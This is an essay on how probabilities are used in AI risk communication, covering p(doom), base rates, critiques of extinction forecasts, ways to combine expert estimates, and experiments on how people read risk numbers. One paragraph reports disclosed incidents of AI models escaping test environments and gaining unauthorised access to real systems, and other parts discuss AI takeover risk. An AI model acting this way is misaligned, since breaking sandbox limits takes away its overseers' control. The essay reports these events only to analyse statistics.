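# Numbers in AI risk communication: when they clarify and when they mislead

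## What a risk number says

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. News organisations around the world put the figure in headlines, including CBS News in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). A listener can infer from the figure only that one well-placed person is seriously worried. It does not follow that one in ten comparable technologies has ended this way, that a calculation produced the number, or that Anthropic stands behind it.

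Risk numbers are common in both warnings and reassurances about AI. They range from counts of failures in product tests to probabilities of human extinction. They look alike but differ in where they come from and how they could be corrected.

### Frequencies and credences

In everyday use, a probability can be a frequency, meaning the share of cases in which something happens, or a credence, meaning how strongly a person believes something. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of extinction probabilities, gives an example of each. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt found from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. Someone who gives a 50% chance that this afternoon's meeting will be a waste of time is reporting his own confidence, without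 consulting a table of past meetings.

A credence is a person's degree of belief that something will happen. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer for newcomers to AI safety, illustrates the idea with betting. A person who thinks a team has a 20% chance of winning might bet against it at 4 to 1, even if the two teams have never met. Philosophers disagree about whether a credence can mean more than a willingness to bet when the event has no precedent. But every published probability of human extinction from AI is a credence, however a headline presents it.

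A traveller's flight can illustrate the remaining terms. If 20 of the last 100 flights on her route left late, the *base rate* of delay is 20%. A base rate is how often an event occurs in a defined group of cases, before considering anything particular to the current one. That group is the *reference class*, and she could choose a different one, such as winter evening departures, for which the base rate might be 35%. The *denominator* is the total number of flights among which she counts the late ones. Without it, "twenty late flights" could describe a terrible week or an excellent year. A *conditional probability* assumes that something else is true, so a 70% chance of delay if it snows shouldn't worry her in July. Her airline's app has good *calibration* if, among flights it gives a 10% chance of delay, about one in ten leaves late. If her airline loses one bag in every thousand and a rival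 loses two, the rival's *relative risk* is 2, while the *absolute risk* is higher by one bag in a thousand. "Twice as likely to lose your bag" and "one more bag in a thousand" both describe this difference correctly, but they leave different impressions.

### Where the numbers come from

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, insisted in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be open to disproof. That is a fair standard for any risk number, but how a number could be disproved depends on whether it came from a count, a model, a panel's answers to a question, or a comparison with another danger.

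Counts are the simplest risk numbers. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything*. Calculating the rate, or the share of test runs that end in unauthorised access, also requires the total number of runs. Three incidents in 300 runs would be a very different finding from three in 3 million. A recount of the logs would show that the rate was wrong if it found a fourth incident or runs that had been left out.

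A model combines several inputs by a rule. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20% and explained some of what went into it. He gave a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI or people would turn the technology against humanity at scale. Multiplying those two gives more than 25%, so something else must have lowered his figure. This is only a sketch of a model, but other people can inspect its parts. If human-level AI doesn't exist by 2033, that will be some evidence against the first input. A missing step, or a false assumption about how the inputs depend on each other, would make the result unreliable however good the inputs were. The second input is still a credence, even when it is multiplied by another number.

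An elicited probability comes from asking people a set question. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Neil Thompson, Peter Slattery and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see their peers' reasoning and revise their answers (IDM, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*). This panel went through three rounds in late 2025. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts gave at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm over five years if current trends continue. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

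A single 10% forecast is hard to test, because even if it is right, the event should not happen nine times in ten. Eighteen such forecasts provide a little more evidence. If each figure is right, an average of about two of the 18 areas should produce a catastrophe within the five years. If the risks are independent, the probability that none does is 0.9 to the power of 18, or about 15%, so five years without a catastrophe would be mild evidence that the experts' estimates were too high. But if one underlying cause drives all the risks together, there is a 90% chance that nothing happens, and five years without a catastrophe would be very little evidence. The same arithmetic is why the researchers warn against combining the 18 figures into one in the study's press release, GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The chance of at least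 one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent and 10% if they shared one cause, and the study does not establish which is nearer the truth.

Comparisons set AI beside a danger that people already know. In the same release, Thompson remarked that nuclear power and aviation would treat risks at that level as intolerable. It is hard to believe that regulators in those industries would accept such odds for harm on that scale. But the remark could mislead a listener who assumed that the risks were measured in the same way. Aviation's rates come from long records of flights and failures, while the AI figure is a panel's opinion about an entire technology over five years. The comparison therefore supports a conclusion about how much risk societies tolerate elsewhere, but it doesn't measure the risk of AI against that of aircraft.

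Some comparisons contain no numbers. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes a 2023 statement, signed by leading AI researchers and executives, that placed the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". This is a claim about what deserves priority, which people can dispute but can't refute by counting past pandemics.

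### "A 10% chance of doom"

The best-known number in the field is usually called p(doom), short for "probability of doom", and it is a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term apparently dates from 2009 and came from a Boston programmer, according to a New York Times account that L'Express retells. The programmer, a sceptic named Tim Tyler, used it in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, to ask why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently. It remained an in-joke until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent researchers began to warn the public. In spring 2024, Android Authority's *AI apocalypse* (2024) described it as a tongue-in-cheek measure that Silicon Valley had started to discuss seriously, and that same year an Australian rock band named its record label after it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025)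 explained the term to general readers as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity.

A complete risk statement names the event, the period, the population at risk, the conditions it assumes and the source of the number. "A 10% chance of doom" has none of the five. Written out, it might read:

> In one AI researcher's personal judgement, there is a 10% chance that AI will kill all humans by September 2036, allowing for whatever companies and governments do about it.

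Most of this comes from Hubinger's own wording, as quoted in Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*, though his figure was "greater than" 10%. The final clause is a guess, because the quote doesn't make clear whether he meant a world that carries on as it is now. He added that the risk from today's models is low, so his figure must rest mainly on systems that nobody has built yet.

People mean different things by p(doom). *Disambiguating Doom*, a LessWrong post, separates the death of billions, the extinction of humanity, and the loss of much of the future's moral value, which need not involve anyone dying. Many writers add a fourth event, disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer control their future. The period may run to 2030, for ten years, to 2100, or indefinitely. Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, noted that the podcaster Lex Fridman seems to mean the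 chance that AI kills us at any time. The figure may be unconditional, or assume that somebody builds superintelligence, or assume that nobody takes further precautions. It may be the speaker's own impression or a figure adjusted for the opinions of others. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, gave over 50% as his own impression and 10–20% after adjusting for other people's opinions. Four events, four periods, three sets of conditions and two kinds of judgement make 96 different claims, any of which a speaker could mean by "my p(doom) is 10%".

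Estimates called p(doom) can measure very different things. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote in 2023 that he saw about a 50% chance of humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of an AI takeover. Either figure could be quoted as his p(doom). Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave 50% in October 2026 on the assumption that superintelligence gets built. Someone who accepted his figure but thought superintelligence only 20% likely in the period at issue would put the chance of disaster by that route at 10%, while agreeing with him about how dangerous the technology is.

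People can also give different numbers when they expect the same outcome. A comment under *Stop talking about p(doom)* imagines two people who agree that AI will very probably disempower humanity and will probably not exterminate it. One counts disempowerment as doom and gives 90%. The other counts only extinction, gives 5%, and says that building AI is worth the risk. They seem to disagree about the facts, but they actually disagree about whether building AI is worth losing control of the future. *Taboo P(doom)* adds that preventing extinction and preventing disempowerment plausibly take different measures, which is a practical reason to keep the two separate. A reader of that post warned that some people will hear p(doom) as "the probability that we are doomed", as though the outcome were already fixed.

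Journalists also drop or alter the parts. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger correctly on "the next decade", but the summary above it uses "this decade". If a 10% chance were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4% would fall before the end of 2030, and less if the danger comes from systems that don't exist yet. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* presented a 10% estimate from the Delphi study as less alarming than Hinton's 10% for the death of all humans. The Delphi figure is for a million deaths or a $100 billion loss, and the study gave it for each of many risks, but NDTV reported it as a single chance. In November 2026, the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) included a number, a date and a researcher, but no event. The summary mentioned human survival, critical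 infrastructure and livelihoods, and 50% would be a very different claim about each.

### When a number clarifies

A number clarifies if it moves someone's judgement closer to the evidence or improves a decision, and misleads if it moves their judgement further from the evidence. It is performative if changing it, say from 10% to 5% or 20%, would not change what anyone infers or does.

The reason to use numbers is that they clarify what people mean. *What is "p(doom)"?* points out that "I'm optimistic" may mean a risk below 1% to one person and below 20% to another. Those two could talk for an hour without noticing this twentyfold difference, but giving numbers would quickly reveal it.

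Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that inside an AI laboratory a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. To the extent that a speaker means this, the figure is performative, since 5% would have conveyed it just as well. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, has given a range from 99.9% to 99.999999%. The chance of survival is 100,000 times smaller at the top of that range than at the bottom, but it is hard to think of a decision that depends on which end is right. This is false precision, which means stating a number more exactly than the evidence allows.

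Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing did much to popularise the worry about AI, once said in an online argument that the odds of AI wiping out humanity were above 10%. He added that a good case for a figure under 1% would make AI the wrong thing to spend additional resources on. The 10% is open to doubt, but the threshold tied his estimate to a decision. When a speaker can't make a connection like that, it may be better to ask which policies he wants instead of asking for a probability, as a commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* suggested.

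The same figure can pass the tests with one audience and fail them with another. Axios notes that people outside the laboratories hear 10% as a finding about a product, as they would if it came from an aircraft maker's head of safety. A colleague who knows that the number is one person's credence may learn something from it, but a listener who takes it for a failure rate ends up with a less accurate view of the evidence. There is also no record of outcomes for scoring anyone's judgement about extinction, so the first two tests can only check whether people who have heard the number can say who believes what, about which event, and by when. L'Express, for example, misattributed the 10% to Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic colleague whose resignation had prompted Hubinger's post.

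## Whether an unprecedented event can have a probability

Humans have never gone extinct, so there is no record from which to estimate a base rate. Some critics conclude that a probability of extinction is meaningless, or at least that governments shouldn't act on it. The same difficulty arises outside AI, and philosophers worked through it using much more ordinary cases.

### The reference class problem

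Any event belongs to many groups, and the rate can differ from one group to the next. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Most of them used to regard it as a weakness of the view that probabilities are frequencies, but Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that every informative theory of probability has its own version. If probabilities are degrees of belief, a theory of which degrees of belief are reasonable has to specify what evidence to use, and so which group to look at. A theory that leaves this open avoids the problem but gives nobody a reason to be guided by the resulting probability.

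Hájek proposed that probabilities are always conditional. A man has one chance of reaching 80 given that he smokes and another given that he runs marathons, but he has no unconditional chance of reaching 80. This removes the puzzle about which probability is the true one but, as Hájek conceded, it doesn't help anyone decide which one to act on.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, illustrate the reference class problem with a case from legal philosophy. At a rodeo, 1% of the crowd paid to get in, but 90% of the former boy scouts and 67% of the Canadians did. Alfred, who is in the crowd, is a Canadian former boy scout. The chance that he paid depends on which group is used, and there are no data for the group that fits him best because he is its only member.

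Insurers and hospitals manage despite this because they make thousands of predictions. Roth and Tolbert argue that if two models give very different predictions for a large number of people, an analyst can look at what happened to those people. At least one of the models will be wrong about them, and the analyst can correct it. The method doesn't help with a single case such as human extinction. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods*, a review of ways to quantify extinction risk, quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that nobody can test apocalyptic claims by experiment, "at least not more than once".

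### Three base rates for AI

A writer on Richard Hanania's website showed how much a base rate for extinction can depend on the choice of reference class. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since they began farming, and humanity has survived all of them, which suggests a base rate of about 0%. But a more intelligent human-like species has also succeeded a less intelligent one about a dozen times, and the older species disappeared each time. Using those cases instead gives a base rate of about 100%.

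The 0% is less reassuring than it looks. If every major invention had carried a 2% chance of ending humanity, we would still have had about a 13% chance of surviving 100 of them. And because only survivors can count, the count would be zero whatever the risk had been. Still, *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, a blog post that derives base rates from past disasters, points out that the mere presence of a new technology can't justify a figure far above the base rate, since so many technologies have appeared without a catastrophe. Someone who thinks AI is much more dangerous than that has to name something about it that earlier inventions lacked.

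The usual answer is intelligence, which is why people turn to encounters between species. The 100% figure is also doubtful, because some of those older species may have evolved into their successors or died out for reasons unrelated to those successors. The rate also depends on which species one counts. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, used both the share of large animals that died out soon after humans arrived and projected extinction rates for mammals in the present era. Humans seem to have helped exterminate many of the large animals they met, but most mammal species are still alive. So even people who agree that AI resembles a more capable species could start from very different rates. Many of these extinctions also took centuries or longer, which makes them a poor guide to the next ten years.

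A third class is predicted apocalypses. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as earlier candidates for the end of civilisation, with AI as the latest. The political scientist Ryan Briggs has made a similar argument from the long record of people who expected gods or other super-beings to end the world, according to Cold Button Issues' *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*. The base rate is again 0%, but it measures how often such predictions come true, not how often the dangers are real. It is a good reason to doubt a prediction one knows nothing else about, but a weaker one once one can examine the argument behind it. Some of the failed predictions also concerned real dangers that people then worked to reduce, so civilisation's survival since 1945 does not show that nuclear weapons are harmless.

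One response is to average the base rates of all the classes. Freitas Groff did this with a weighted geometric mean, a kind of average that multiplies the values together. A single zero would have made the whole result zero, so he replaced any rate of exactly 0 or 1 with the next most extreme value. He also used intuition to give some classes less weight. Averaging therefore doesn't avoid the problem of choosing a class, because someone still has to choose how much each class counts. Users of LessWrong call the exchange of rival base rates "reference class tennis", and the writer on Hanania's website agrees with them that it has no winner. Arguing about how AI resembles or differs from each class is still useful, because that argument is about AI itself.

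### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or an appeal to the forecaster's own judgement. In their view, all three fail for extinction from AI.

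Estimating a probability by induction requires a reference class of similar past events, and Narayanan and Kapoor place events on a scale by how good the available class is. Past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to future ones. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which the insurer can tolerate. The choice matters more for political events. A forecaster estimating the chance that Greece would leave the euro, which it never did, could have classed an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For extinction from AI, the available classes are far worse. Narayanan and Kapoor considered animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, and judged that none of them bears on whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

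Deduction requires a theory, and astronomers have a good one for asteroid impacts. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can extend the curve to impacts larger than any they have observed. Data from nuclear tests and some physics allow them to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and destroy agriculture. They can therefore give a credible probability for a catastrophe that no human has witnessed. Nobody has a comparable curve running from the failures of present AI systems to human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that people have tried to predict how much computation human-level AI will need by comparing it with the brain, but the assumptions are much weaker than those about asteroids, and the predictions don't address loss of control.

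The remaining option is to rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster who offers a personal probability still has to base it on past cases or a theory, and merely avoids having to explain that basis. A good track record might make up for the missing explanation, but establishing one for rare events is very hard.

Narayanan and Kapoor also made a separate political argument, that a state should not limit its citizens' freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor held that a state must be able to give its citizens the same kind of justification. They gave the example of restricting the open release of AI models, which would burden particular companies and users to guard against a speculative danger. They recommended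 policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

Their conclusion is narrower than its opponents sometimes assume. They did not object to extinction forecasts as academic work or as an aid to private decision-makers. In the preface to the October 2026 reissue, they added that they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead and that quantitative forecasts are good in general. They also noted that Narayanan advises a project that surveys experts about the course of AI. They were writing for the people who receive the forecasts, especially policymakers, who may assume that the numbers come from a validated method.

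Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about government is stronger than their argument about method. The argument about method establishes that extinction probabilities are poorly supported, but they themselves call the lack of a reference class a matter of degree. How much support a number needs depends on how it will be used. An estimate too weak to distinguish 1% from 10% might still justify a precaution that imposes little burden.

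### Replies to the argument

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied that people make claims about the future anyway and that numbers make those claims clearer. In her example, one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. AI then enables a cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack a 1% chance, so they raise their estimate to one in a thousand. The second had given it 80%, so they raise theirs only to 10.2%. Comparing their numbers shows that they had disagreed partly about events that would come much sooner than extinction.

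The example contains an inconsistency that supports her case. A 1% chance of an attack that would raise the risk to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the figure the first person gave. Nobody could have found this inconsistency if the first person had only called the risk "negligible".

Hickman also argued that probabilities let people hold forecasters accountable. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% by 11 February 2022, about two weeks before it happened, while newspapers were publishing confident articles on both sides. Anyone can now check who was closer. This works for questions that resolve soon, including many about AI, and someone who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress has probably misunderstood something. But forecasts of extinction can't be checked this way, and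 skill at short-term questions may not carry over to them.

In *p(doom)* (2023), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI's abilities, wrote that people who dismiss a risk because nobody can estimate it confuse what we can know with what can happen. Nobody can say precisely how likely a catastrophe from synthetic biology is, but that is no reason to skip precautions against one. Marcus is right that a risk can be real even if we can't estimate it, but the same is true of the alien landing. A government can't prepare for every danger it can't rule out, so it needs some way of ranking them, and that requires at least a rough judgement of likelihood.

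If risk estimates are unreliable, reassurances about the risk are also harder to justify. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader accepted that policies should be helpful if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they shouldn't also be helpful if it is high.

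Narayanan and Kapoor give part of an answer in a footnote, where they place the burden of evidence on those who want to restrict freedom and so set aside the reasons why forecasts might be too low. That may be the right rule for deciding who must justify a new law, but it doesn't show that the law is unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor can defend their claim that restrictions would increase the risk without estimating that risk, since one can know that brakes make a car safer without knowing how often it would crash. But people who want restrictions can argue in the same way. If extinction probabilities are too weak to support a ban, an estimate that the risk is under 1% is also too weak to support doing nothing, so both sides have to rely on arguments about how particular policies would work.

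### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

Part of the trouble may be that one number has to express both how likely a person thinks an event is and how little that person knows about it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed separating the two. His method comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics.

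Lohn explains it with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides: one has a star and two are blank. The next roll involves randomness, because you don't know which side will come up, and ignorance, because you don't know what is on the other three sides. There are three reasonable answers to slightly different questions about a star:

- You know of one star among six sides, so the evidence that a star will come up has a strength of 1/6. Lohn calls this *Belief*.
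- Two sides are certainly blank, and a star is possible on the other four. That gives 4/6, which he calls *Plausibility*.
- One in three of the sides you have seen has a star, so if the unseen sides are similar the *probability* is 1/3.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility, here 3/6, measures the ignorance. If you looked at every side of the die, all three answers would become the same number.

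For AI, Lohn represents an expert's position as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C and Plausibility is C + I. He calculates a probability by leaving out ignorance, using p = C/(C+N). An expert who says 25% could therefore hold [C, N, I] = [0.25, 0.75, 0] or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The first expert claims to know everything relevant and finds three times as much evidence against catastrophe as for it. The second has almost no evidence, but it splits in the same proportion. A policymaker should treat the two differently, because more research would be a waste of money if the first expert were right and the obvious thing to fund if the second were.

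The conversion rule is the weak part of the proposal. For an expert with modest evidence for catastrophe, none against it and a great deal of ignorance, [0.2, 0, 0.8], the rule gives 0.2/0.2, a probability of 1. For total ignorance, [0, 0, 1], it gives 0/0, which is undefined. Small changes in the inputs can also change the result a lot. If the ignorant expert described earlier lowered N from 0.003 to 0.001, the probability would rise from 25% to 50%.

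Another rule would split the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe. The table compares the two.

| [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's rule | Probability with ignorance split equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
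| [0.2, 0, 0.8] | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| [0, 0, 1] | 0 | 1 | none | 0.5 |

Lohn's two experts no longer share a probability under the equal split, so his illustration depends on his rule. But his general point, that people with very different evidence can report the same number, holds under either rule. The equal split, for example, gives 25% to both [0, 0.5, 0.5] and [0.25, 0.75, 0]. People can also report different numbers when they have the same evidence for catastrophe. Lohn shows that the sceptical and concerned groups in an earlier forecasting study, whose probabilities differed 250-fold, could in principle have had identical Belief and differed only in the evidence against catastrophe and the extent of their ignorance.

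Lohn acknowledges that there are several ways to combine different experts' positions, and that these can give different and sometimes paradoxical results. Experts who rate the strength of evidence are also still putting a number on something nobody knows, and they may be worse at this than at estimating probabilities, which they have practised more. He warns, citing the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that Belief and Plausibility can't always be read as the lowest and highest values the probability could have. Pearl, a long-standing critic of the theory, granted in a 1990 paper that it offers a rich language for describing evidence, but he objected that its methods for updating and combining beliefs don't give a sound basis for decisions.

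The everyday words "belief" and "plausibility", which Lohn counts as an advantage, could also mislead the public. A Plausibility of 0.997 can mean merely that the expert knows next to nothing, but a newspaper reader would surely take "99.7% plausible" as a warning of near-certain disaster. The simplest and safest part of Lohn's proposal is that policymakers keep asking for a probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against it. Experts can answer the two added questions without a conversion rule or even a number.

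### Combining two experts

Lohn considers two experts who put the chance of catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If the experts have independent evidence, their combined estimate could be 4% or 81%, even though a figure between 15% and 20%, about 17%, seems natural.

The calculation uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The first expert's odds are 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18, and the second's are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Each expert began with some probability before looking at any evidence, and then adjusted it. If they began from the same place, the rule for combining them is:

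> combined odds = (first expert's odds × second expert's odds) ÷ starting odds

If both started at 50%, which is odds of 1, the combined odds are 0.044, a probability of about 4%. If both started at 1%, the starting odds are 1/99. Dividing by 1/99 multiplies the result by 99, so the combined odds are about 4.4, a probability of about 81%.

The reason is that 15% reflects different evidence in the two cases. An expert who started at 50% and ended at 15% found evidence against catastrophe. So did the colleague who went from 50% to 20%, and two separate bodies of such evidence should lower the estimate more than either one alone. An expert who started at 1% and ended at 15% found evidence for catastrophe strong enough to multiply the odds by about 17. The colleague who went from 1% to 20% found evidence that multiplied them by about 25. Someone who has both bodies of evidence should multiply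 the odds by both factors.

The reference class problem therefore remains. A person who thinks of AI as one more invention might start with a probability of 1% or lower, while a person who thinks of it as a more capable species might start at 50% or higher. Two published probabilities don't show which starting points produced them, so a reader can't tell whether, taken together, they are alarming or reassuring.

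Dempster–Shafer theory doesn't avoid this choice either. If Lohn treats the probability that the experts didn't assign to catastrophe as support for it not happening, the theory's standard rule gives 4%, the same result as a 50% starting point. If he treats that remainder as ignorance, the combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. Lohn observes that an expert who gives only a single probability hasn't said which interpretation to use.

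All of this assumes that the experts' evidence is independent, but experts who have read the same papers share evidence. Suppose two people start at 1%, read the same report and both arrive at 15%. The multiplication rule would put them jointly at about 76%, but the second reader has added no evidence, so the sensible answer is still 15%. For experts who differ only in how they interpret shared evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a method similar to averaging, which puts 15% and 20% at about 17%. Most experts on AI risk probably share some of their evidence, since they know the same arguments but have different experience. In a Delphi study, where the experts share their reasoning, multiplying the final figures would count much of the evidence many times.

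### Ranges instead of single numbers

A simpler way to admit ignorance is to give a range, such as 1% to 30%. Philosophers call such ranges imprecise probabilities. A range avoids false precision and may be enough to make a decision. In a comment on Marcus's article, Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student who has worked on estimating such risks, suggested that people first ask at what probabilities their decision would change. If they would do the same thing at any probability from 10% to 90%, and every plausible estimate falls in that range, they can stop arguing about the number.

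A range may not settle a decision if it includes the probability at which the decision changes. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a $20 billion loss. It is worth buying, on average, if the chance of the loss is above 5%. The precaution is therefore worth buying if the range is 6% to 30%, and not if it is 1% to 4%. If the range is 1% to 30%, the decision-maker needs a further rule. Preparing for the worst case gives control of the decision to whoever proposes the highest figure. Requiring a policy to pay for itself even at the bottom of the range, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, gives control to whoever proposes the lowest. The ends of the range are also matters of judgement, so people who couldn't agree on a probability may not agree on a range either.

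## Experiments on how people understand risk numbers

A sensible probability or range can still mislead if the listener takes it to mean something other than what the speaker intended. Psychologists and political scientists have tested this in medicine, climate science and intelligence analysis. Their experiments did not involve AI, so applying the results to AI is an inference, which is fairly safe for a software error rate but much weaker for a probability of human extinction.

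### Counting cases

Suppose a company runs a detector to find people who misuse its chatbot. Of 10 million conversations, 100 are malicious. The detector catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. If it flags a conversation, how likely is that conversation to be malicious?

It is tempting to answer 95%, but counting the conversations gives a very different result:

- Of the 100 malicious conversations, the detector flags 95.
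- Of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, it flags 0.1%, or about 10,000.
- It therefore raises about 10,095 flags, and 95 of them are right.

Fewer than 1 flag in 100 is right. The same calculation with percentages uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

> P(malicious, given a flag) = (0.00001 × 0.95) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.95 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0094

Counting also shows how the company could improve the detector. Even if it caught all 100 malicious conversations, only about 1% of its flags would be right. For half of them to be right, the company would have to cut false alarms from 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations to about 1 in 100,000.

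*Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (2026) defines natural frequencies as whole-number counts that keep the structure of the original sample, so that a reader can see which group is part of which. The classic experiments are in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995). One of their problems concerned breast cancer screening. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, or about 8%. When an earlier researcher gave 100 physicians a similar problem in percentages, 95 of them put the answer between 70% and 80%.

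Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students at the University of Salzburg 15 such problems, each in two versions a week apart. They counted an answer as correct only if the number was right and the student's written working showed a valid method. The students solved 16% or 28% of the problems with percentages and 46% or 50% with natural frequencies, depending on which quantities the problem supplied.

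The students' most common error, in 14% of all answers, was to give the share of the whole group that had both the disease and a positive test, which is 8 in 1,000 in the cancer problem. Someone who did this with the detector would get 95 in 10 million and conclude that its flags are worthless. In about 6% of answers, students gave the share of ill people who test positive, which for the detector would be 95%. So people can underestimate or overestimate the danger, and warning them only about overestimating it isn't enough to correct them.

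Later results are less impressive. A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found that 24% of people solved such problems with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities, according to *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018). Professionals do better. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, 39% of managers' answers were correct with natural frequencies and 20% with percentages. Physicians got 46% right with frequencies in a later study by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999). The students, the managers and the people in the meta-analysis started from very different levels, but natural frequencies raised each group's success rate by 19 to 30 percentage points.

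Most people in the meta-analysis still failed with the better format. Weber and colleagues found that many who failed had turned the counts back into percentages and then made mistakes in the harder calculation. The Salzburg students may have done unusually well because they spent more than an hour on their first 15 problems, and few people give a news story that much attention. A company that wants the public to understand its detector should probably print the answer, "about 1 flag in 100 is right", with the counts beside it as an explanation.

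Psychologists also disagree about why the format works. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage suggested that the human mind evolved to learn from counts of events, and that counts also need less arithmetic. Others think the format helps because it shows how the groups fit inside each other, which a well-laid-out problem in percentages can also do. Both sides would expect little benefit unless the counts come from one group. If each percentage is rewritten separately, as "1 in 100,000 conversations is malicious" and "1 in 1,000 harmless conversations gets flagged", the two rates have different denominators and the reader still has to do the multiplication.

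### Denominators, relative risks and numeracy

Natural frequencies can mislead people who notice the number of victims but pay too little attention to the number of people at risk, an error called denominator neglect. Kimihiko Yamagishi showed this in 1997 by asking people to rate the danger of various causes of death. They rated a disease that kills 1,286 out of every 10,000 people as more dangerous than one that kills 24.14 out of every 100, although the second is nearly twice as deadly.

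Figures about the detector can mislead in the same way. "The company wrongly accused 10,000 users" and "the company wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless conversations" could describe the same week, but the first makes the detector sound much worse. Neither statement shows that nearly all the flags are wrong, which someone needs to know before banning a user because of a flag. Comparing two risks over the same denominator, such as 1,286 in 10,000 and 2,414 in 10,000, removes this source of error.

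A relative risk leaves out even more, because it doesn't show how large either risk is. In 1993 David Malenka and colleagues offered patients a choice between two equally effective drugs. More than half chose the drug whose benefit was described as a relative reduction in risk, and far fewer chose the one described with an absolute reduction. The meta-analysis of natural frequencies can also be reported either way. Natural frequencies made people six times as likely to find the answer, but the number who found it rose from 4 in 100 to 24 in 100, which is useful but still leaves most people without the answer. When a test finds that one AI model fails twice as often as another, readers likewise need to know both failure rates.

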